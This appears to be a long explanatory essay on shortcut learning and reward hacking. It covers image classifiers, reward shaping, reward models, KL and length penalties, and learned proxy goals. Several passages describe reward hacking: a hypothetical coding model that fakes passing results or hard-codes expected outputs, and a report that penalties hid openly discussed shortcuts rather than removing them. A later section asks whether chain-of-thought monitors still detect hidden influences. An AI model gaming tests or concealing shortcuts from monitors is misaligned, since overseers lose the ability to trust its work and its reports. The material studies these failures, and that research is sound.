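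Balancing both cues closed both shortcuts, but average accuracy fell to 71.1%. For each kind of car, only 0.25% of the training images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object. Keeping equal numbers from every group therefore meant discarding 99% of the images, which left the network too few to learn much about cars.

Alavi explains the whac-a-mole effect with a linear model that adds up a weight for each cue. Cues that are more reliable in the training data have larger weights. Randomising a cue sets its weight to zero and, in the simplest version of the model, leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose the weights are 3 for the car, 2 for the background and 4 for the object. If a cue is misleading, its weight is subtracted instead of added, and the answer is right if the total is positive.

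| Misleading cues | No shortcut closed | Background closed | Object closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Background | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Object | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Closing the background shortcut makes the model fail whenever the object points to the wrong answer. The object's vote is still 4, but the background no longer helps to outvote it. A network can therefore get worse on one group without relying more on the remaining shortcut. Closing the object shortcut instead makes every answer right, although the background still has a vote. In Alavi's model, the answers are right for every group if the intended feature has a larger vote than the remaining shortcuts combined.

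The model also predicts that closing any shortcut will improve the worst case, here from −3 to −1 or 1. The UrbanCars results fit this prediction. Using only the background labels still improved accuracy on images where both cues were misleading.

Alavi tested the predictions on a deep network that had to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Among the statistically significant changes in a group's accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. In another test, Alavi added four more shortcuts and closed only the original four. Learning to ignore those did not teach the network to ignore the new ones, and its accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on images where only the new ones were misleading.

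Networks also learn different shortcuts at different times, which complicates methods that try to detect shortcuts automatically. Several of these methods train a network briefly and treat its mistakes as signs of a shortcut. On UrbanCars, the network's answers matched the background 83% of the time after one pass through the data and 71% after two, while agreement with the object rose from 61% to over 70%. When one method used the network from the first pass, it reduced the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points, but the drop from misleading objects grew to 24.7 points. With the network from the second pass, the drops were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

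Natural images can also contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made the network rely less on texture but slightly more on the watermark, which now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is weak evidence for the whac-a-mole effect, because the six-point difference is only three of ImageNet's 50 test images of cartons.

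Closing a shortcut can also seem to work because nobody has tested for the next one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the usual tests because they show that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it uses the features its designers intended.

### The bicycle that went in circles

The same thing can happen when designers repair a reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. To make this easier to learn, they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal, but at first they did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

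Suppose the rider earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 5 metres, it gets about 10 metres closer during one half of each lap and 10 metres further away during the other half. It therefore earns about 10 points a lap for as long as it keeps circling. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points once, so circling has earned more after 11 laps.

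Taking away a point for every metre in the wrong direction brings the total for a lap to zero. Potential-based shaping, which would also have kept the boat in CoastRunners from gaining by going in circles, is the general form of this correction. The designers choose a potential Φ(s) for every state s, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner gets an extra reward of

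γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over a whole ride, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except the first potential cancels out. If the rider starts 100 metres from the goal, the extra rewards are worth 100 points in total, whatever the rider does. With γ = 0.99, a rider that stands still gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step, which also comes to 100 points when discounted over all future steps. Circling therefore earns no more of the extra reward than standing still or riding to the goal, and only the original reward for arriving can make one better than another.

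Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that any other extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment. Shaping can make the intended solution quicker to find, but if a shortcut is the best policy under the original reward, it will still be the best under the shaped reward.

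### When can a proxy not be hacked?

In most applications, the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

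Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are actually worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the more valuable kitchen.

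The safe cases disappear once the robot can also choose the probability of cleaning each room. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is no longer unhackable. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is 0. If it cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, both rewards average 0.5. The second policy earns a higher proxy reward, although it is worse for the owner.

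Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the available policies include an open set, which means roughly that training can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy must therefore rank every pair of policies as the true reward does, including pairs of bad policies. A designer who could write such a proxy would already know how to rank every policy correctly. Considering only near-optimal policies does not help, because they also include an open set.

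The result is more encouraging when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy with a different ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require more variety among the policies. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them must agree with the true ranking or reverse it. But the finite case offers little protection in practice, because reinforcement learning usually adjusts probabilities gradually instead of choosing from a fixed list of policies.

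A hackable reward may never be hacked, because the definition also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a system learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ignores the climate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues for proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a given reference policy.

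### Correcting a reward model

Language models often train on scores from a reward model, a second network that learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so designers may subtract points for length. Potential-based shaping can't penalise length in this way, because when a model gives one answer to each prompt, the shaping would add the same amount to every possible answer to that prompt.

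Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else a length penalty changes. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning at three penalty strengths, with four runs of each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a designer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

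Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that removing expressions of doubt shortens an answer without lowering its score, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but the shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning, and the experiment used only one language model and one reward model.

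Designers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same correction gets identical test results in four cases but has different effects after training, because the language models start training from different places. Testers can tell the cases apart if they also examine the answers the models give after training and measure features other than the one they corrected. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to establish success.

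The researchers also retested two published corrections. One reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts while the reward model is still being trained. For each pair of answers, they rewrite the preferred one to change its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content, and measure how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. In the simplest case, with one rewrite that leaves the preferred answer ahead, the pair's weight in training is 1 minus this change, with a minimum of 0.1. If the lead falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the weight is 0.6. Pairs whose scores depend on surface features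 therefore have less influence on later training.

On the hard questions of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, this raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and that of an eight-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. These are real gains, but picking between two answers at random would score 50%. The weights also had to be updated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts they were trying to detect.

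Liu and colleagues tested their improved reward models on fixed sets of answers and did not train a language model against them. If Lamparth and colleagues' argument is right, these tests cannot rule out that such training would exploit some other feature.

A penalty can also hide a shortcut instead of closing it. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model for the shortcuts it openly discussed did not make it take fewer of them.

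### When a fix works

Closing a shortcut produces the intended solution when that solution becomes the easiest one left for the system to reach. Suppose a coding model starts out faking a passing result in 2% of its attempts, writing the expected outputs into its code in 0.5%, and solving the problem properly in 0.1%. All three earn the same reward, and all other attempts earn nothing. The table shows the final share of each kind of attempt under the replicator equation.

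| Shortcuts closed | Faked result | Written-in outputs | Proper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Faking | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Closing the first shortcut makes proper solutions four times as common, but in most cases where the system would have used that shortcut, it uses the second one instead. A designer who checked only for faked results would wrongly conclude that the fix had worked completely.

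The system also has to be able to find the intended solution. After Karl Sims stopped his evolved creatures from scoring by falling over, they learned to walk, because evolution could produce working limbs. When Qi and colleagues closed the loopholes in GenProg's tests, it eventually produced no patches, because it could make so few of the correct repairs.

Image networks show the same limit. When Alavi closed all four shortcuts in the cat-and-dog images, worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 70.9%. That network had started from random parameters and could reach only about 73% using the animals alone. To do much better, it would have needed more images or useful features from earlier training, and closing another shortcut would not have been enough.

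## What does regularisation change?

Regularisation adds a second quantity to the objective besides fit to the data. In its most common form, the optimiser minimises

loss on the data + strength × cost

where the designers decide what counts as a cost. They can charge for large parameters, confident outputs, distance from an earlier model or long answers. Each choice makes different solutions cheap, so a regulariser helps only if the intended solution is cheaper than the shortcut by the new measure. If the shortcut is cheaper, regularisation can make a model rely on it more.

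### When weight decay favours the shortcut

In the model with two features, the background has a scale of 4 and points the wrong way in 5% of examples, while the animal has a scale of 1 and is always right. Without regularisation, the best solution ignores the background. But the background needs a parameter only a quarter as large to produce the same output, and weight decay penalises the square of the parameter, so the penalty for relying on the background is 16 times smaller. The table shows the best solution when the penalty is ½λ times the square of the parameter norm.

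| Strength of weight decay, λ | Background's contribution | Animal's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

When weight decay is stronger than about 0.23, the model follows the background whenever it disagrees with the other cue. Very strong weight decay shrinks both cues' contributions, leaving the model with almost no output.

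In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that linear regression with many features behaves similarly. They measure reliance on a background by combining it with an unrelated foreground and checking how closely the output follows the original label. With no penalty and more examples than parameters, the expected reliance is zero. It rises as the penalty grows, then eventually falls as the outputs shrink.

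They also prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest loss on new examples from the same source lies in the range where reliance on the background is still rising. A background that usually matches the foreground helps a model compensate for limited, noisy data. Designers who tune weight decay on ordinary held-out examples can therefore choose a setting at which the model uses the shortcut.

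Setting weight decay to zero does not always avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli analysed very wide networks with a random first layer and a trained final layer, and found that they behave like linear regression with a penalty even when trained without one. In their experiments, small networks with every layer trained also relied on backgrounds and colours at almost zero weight decay, although the theorem doesn't cover these networks.

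Weight decay had the opposite effect in grokking, because there the generalising circuit needed a smaller parameter norm than the memorising one.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Designers who know the shortcut can use group-robust training, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. In the cow example, the background rule misclassifies 2.5% of all photographs but every photograph of a cow on sand, so its loss under this objective would be very high.

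Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked well for large networks only with unusually strong regularisation. They tested it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so gender was a useful shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images.

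| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group-robust | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted nearly every training image, partly by memorising the small groups. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so the group-robust objective had almost no loss left to reduce.

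For Waterbirds, the strong weight decay was 10,000 times the usual amount. The networks could no longer fit every training image, so the objective determined which errors they made. Ordinary training produced networks that did poorly on the smallest groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% even on the training images. Group-robust training reached 97.5% on the same measure. Without the group-robust objective, stronger weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy, as would be expected from the two-feature model.

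This explanation closely fits the results on CelebA, where the two objectives performed the same under standard regularisation. It fits Waterbirds less well, because group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even though both networks fitted all the training images. The objective may have changed which features the network learned before it reached a perfect fit.

The type of regularisation also mattered. Stronger weight decay did not help a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding group-robust training to early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell by one to three points.

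Early stopping can't be relied on alone, because a network usually learns the easiest feature first. But training for too long can narrow the set of features a network uses. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) studied small networks on data whose classes no straight line can separate, and found that simplicity bias grew stronger late in training. Their experiments on images that each joined a digit to a photograph supported the idea that features from the middle of training are more useful for new tasks.

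### Charging for confident outputs

A network trained on the logistic loss can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* how this can favour a shortcut even when the intended feature is always right. They gave a linear model a shortcut of scale 10 that matched the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, an intended feature of scale 1 that always matched it, and 298 noise features. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes, the model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

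When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest parameter norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using the intended feature alone, this takes a norm of 1, while the shortcut reaches the same margin with a norm of only 0.1 on the examples it gets right.

The model can use noise to memorise the examples the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose there is only one. The noise must then raise that example's margin by 2, from −1 to 1. The example's 298 noise values form a vector of length about 17, so the noise weights need a norm of about 2/17, or 0.12. The combined norm of the shortcut and noise weights is about 0.16. The noise weights also change the other examples' margins a little, but correcting for that still leaves the norm far below 1. Puli and colleagues prove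 that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise features and the shortcut fails on few enough examples. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Starvation*, charges for the output instead of the parameters:

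loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½λ × (output)²

where m is the margin, as before. An output of 2 now costs the same whether it comes from a large feature with a small parameter or from a small feature with a large one. With λ = 0.1, the loss on each example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6.

Suppose the background and the animal each contribute 2 to the output. The margin is then 4 on examples where they agree and 0 on examples where they disagree. The first margin is too large and the second too small, but a model that used only the animal could give every example a margin of 1.6. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their setup, a linear model with fewer parameters than examples must use only the intended feature to give every example the same margin.

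They call losses of this kind margin control and propose three others. The first adds a penalty of λ ln(1 + output²), which punishes very large outputs less severely than spectral decoupling does. σ-stitch replaces any margin m above a threshold u with 2u − m, so with a threshold of 2, a margin of 5 becomes −1. σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

Puli and colleagues compared these losses with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of some demographic groups are a shortcut for detecting toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without using group labels to choose the training settings.

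| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, group labels for tuning | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, group labels for tuning | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, no group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, no group labels | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

All four margin-control losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets, with or without group labels. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the consistency across datasets is good evidence that the losses help.

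Tuning explains part of the much larger gain that Pezeshki and colleagues reported. They raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, but they tuned four extra settings for the task. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary training by tuning only the step size and weight decay. They suggest that large values of both can stop margins from growing, much as margin control does.

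A network trained with spectral decoupling still learns the shortcut. On the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used, the method raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, about the same as invariant risk minimisation, without needing separate environments. But when Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, accuracy was 9.4%, the same as after ordinary training. The network was less confident in the colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test environment to choose the settings, which designers can't normally do.

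Pezeshki and colleagues say that the method works by preventing one feature from starving another. Puli and colleagues attribute the improvement to more equal margins, and point out that the method also works on their linear data, where an assumption behind the starvation theory fails. Their own theorem is limited too, because it requires an intended feature that is always right, and because many different solutions can have equal margins when there are more parameters than examples.

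### Staying close to an earlier model

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a KL penalty, which charges a policy for moving away from the model it started from, called the reference model. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength. KL is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π/π₀), with π the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ the reference model's. If the policy gives some answers twice their original probability, each of those answers contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

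*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. Slightly raising the probability of an answer with reward r changes the objective at a rate of

r − β × (ln(π/π₀) + 1)

At the optimum, this rate is the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. So ln(π/π₀) must equal r/β plus a constant, which gives

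π = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, Z cancels out. As *GARDO* (2025) shows in a study of reward hacking in image generators, their new ratio is the old ratio multiplied by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β.

In the coding example, the reference model fakes a result 20 times as often as it solves the problem properly. If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and faking stays 20 times as common, whatever the value of β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) finds that answers with equal rewards also keep the reference model's proportions in the limit as β approaches zero.

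The intended solution matches the shortcut only if its reward is higher by β × ln 20, or about 3β. If its reward is 1 and the shortcut's is 0.9, β must be below about 0.033 for the intended solution to be favoured. With a stronger penalty, the shortcut is still favoured even though its reward is lower.

The penalty is more useful against a shortcut that scores higher but is rare in the reference model. Suppose the shortcut scores 0.2 higher than the intended solution but is a million times rarer in the reference model. It becomes more common than the intended solution only if β is below 0.2/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014.

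The formula also gives the mixture that the replicator equation reaches at time 1/β. With β = 0.1, the best policy is the mixture at time 10. In this simple model, a KL penalty therefore has the same effect as early stopping.

In practice, training can miss this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the optimal mixture exactly, a small β pushes training towards a narrow set of successful answers. The model can then lose the original proportions between equally rewarded answers.

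Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction protects the less common strategies better but can't guarantee their survival. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a reward lead that is enough for one strategy to take over under this version. A lead of about 20β is enough for a strategy to go from 2% of attempts to 95%. Under the usual penalty, about 7β is enough if the other strategies all have the same reward as each other.

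A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared KL penalties with replay, which trains a model again on correct solutions it found earlier. On a task called MathIR, the model trained with the strongest KL penalty solved 20.7% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for the model trained with replay. On another task, PantryPlan, the reference model's solutions were already varied. There, the model trained with the same penalty kept more variety than the one trained with replay and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts.

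### How far can a policy move before the reward misleads it?

Designers often add a KL penalty because they trust a reward model only on answers similar to those it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how much protection this gives (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained language models to score highly on the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

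The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the curve well:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and the whole gain is gone by about 55. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better gold scores.

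Adding a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty raised the smaller reward model's score instead, widening the gap between apparent and actual quality. Gao and colleagues compare its effect on the gold score to that of early stopping, a similarity we would expect from the replicator equation. They varied the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size, and caution that the result may depend on other training settings.

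The same rise and fall occurs in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), small models and models that must stay close to the reference model rely more on simple features such as answer length. Restricting how far a model can move from the reference may therefore leave it with mainly the easiest features to exploit.

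### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes huge mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus an error. Very large errors are extremely rare if the error is light-tailed and much more common if it is heavy-tailed.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. Under the reference model, one answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Another policy could gain as much with a divergence of about 0.0013 by giving answers with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts. Choosing rarer answers with larger errors can make the penalty as small as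 desired for the same gain, while the policy remains hardly more useful than the reference model.

With a light-tailed error, the same strategy requires a large divergence. For example, if the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), giving answers with an error above 1,000 in 1% of attempts requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit.

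Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, so the favourable theorem may not apply. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, prevents enormous scores, but a policy can still hack the test.

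### Small changes that add up

A policy can also stay close to the reference policy in each action and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated system that controls insulin for diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose is close to what the reference policy would give, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

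Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes, relative to a reference policy, in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They measure these changes with the χ² divergence, which is the average ratio of the new frequency to the old one, minus 1. KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, so if a policy makes an action 1,000 times as common, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. The χ² penalty therefore discourages behaviour that was very rare in the reference policy much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

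They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward might have fallen.

The table gives the true reward in four of their test environments, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

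| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the reference. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway went faster. The usual penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes, but it hardly improved on the reference policy in the pandemic task and did not improve on it in the glucose task. The penalty on states and actions did better in all four tasks.

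Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers would not know in practice. They found that the new penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, so it should be easier to tune. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent. The difference matters for agents that take many steps, because each action affects the states that follow.

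### Does charging for length save waste or invite shortcuts?

Models that write long reasoning are expensive to run, so developers often reward them for writing less. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer gets 0.

Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem carefully in 4,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or use a rule of thumb that takes 500 tokens and is right 70% of the time. With a length penalty of γ = 0.00001, the average reward is 0.86 for careful reasoning and 0.70 for the rule of thumb. The rule of thumb becomes the better policy when γ rises above about 0.00006, and at γ = 0.0001 the average rewards are 0.54 and 0.67. On an easier problem where 500 tokens are enough to be right 90% of the time, any length penalty favours the shorter reasoning without reducing accuracy.

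Applying the same length penalty to every problem therefore reduces waste on some and rewards shortcuts on others. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty for difficulty and compares length only among correct answers. This removes the incentive to give short wrong answers, but a model that copies a planted answer would still receive a higher reward than one that works the problem out, because its response is both correct and short.

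*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shorter reasoning still reveals how a model reaches its answers. The researchers trained three models with four to eight billion parameters on competition maths problems, using three methods to limit length. The first cut the text off at a fixed limit, so answers already below the limit faced no extra pressure to get shorter. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised any difference from it. The third gave correct answers a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

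The first measure was how much the reasoning on one question helped other models predict the answer to a related question. For example, reasoning that raises their accuracy from 60% to 72% provides 30% of the possible improvement. This measure fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers.

Before training with a target length, one model predicted diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and almost never in anyone else. After that training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range and about a quarter of attempts for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still described raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its predictions no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose range.

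Shortening the reasoning didn't always make the answers harder to predict. In one model, the bonus for relative brevity cut the reasoning by 65% and made the answers easier to predict. Across all the settings, the loss of predictability was much more closely related to inconsistent answers than to how much the reasoning was shortened.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also checked whether a monitor reading only the reasoning could detect when a user's opinion or a misleading suggestion had changed the answer. It mostly still could, probably because mentioning such an influence takes only a sentence. The exception was after very heavy shortening. Moderate length penalties therefore do not seem to hide these influences. The test does not measure how often a model takes such shortcuts, so the penalties could still make them more common.

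In open-ended tasks scored by a reward model, the shortcut is often to pad the answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses a length penalty to prevent this. The penalty lowers the reward for answers above a set length and requires longer answers to come with longer reasoning. Padded answers then earn less reward, but a short answer can still exploit the reward model in other ways, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

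## What does this tell us about the goals a trained system acquires?

A shortcut in an image classifier is a rule for giving answers, but some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, apply the same reasoning to goals. If a trained system plans its actions to achieve a goal, that goal may be a simple stand-in for the intended one, because the stand-in scored just as well in training and was easier for training to find. Such a system could be very capable and still do the wrong thing in situations where the two goals require different actions.

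### Goals that look the same in training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish between what people made a thing to do and what the thing itself aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. A chess program compares possible moves and picks the one that scores best by some internal measure. They argue that a neural network might learn to search in a similar way, and its internal measure would then be its goal. The designers choose the training objective but do not choose this goal directly.

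If a network learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with a blue door and some red objects. Training therefore underspecifies the goal, and Hubinger and colleagues expect most goals that fit the training data to be proxies for the intended goal.

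Training can fail to separate two goals even when the data contain enough information to tell them apart. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a system that aims to press the button and one that aims for light both press as often as they can. Because training rewards only behaviour, it doesn't favour either goal.

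### Short descriptions and little computation

Hubinger and colleagues then ask which goals take the fewest resources, and the answer depends on which resource is counted. A general method for searching mazes takes fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours systems that search, and so have goals. It also favours stand-in goals, because there are many of them and some are probably simpler than the intended one.

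Searching takes computation each time the system runs, so a preference for little computation favours fixed habits over search. But if a system searches anyway, the same preference favours a stand-in goal that takes less computation to pursue. Evolution selects for spreading genes, yet people care about food, company and pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Because a penalty on computation discourages search but encourages stand-in goals in systems that do search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword".

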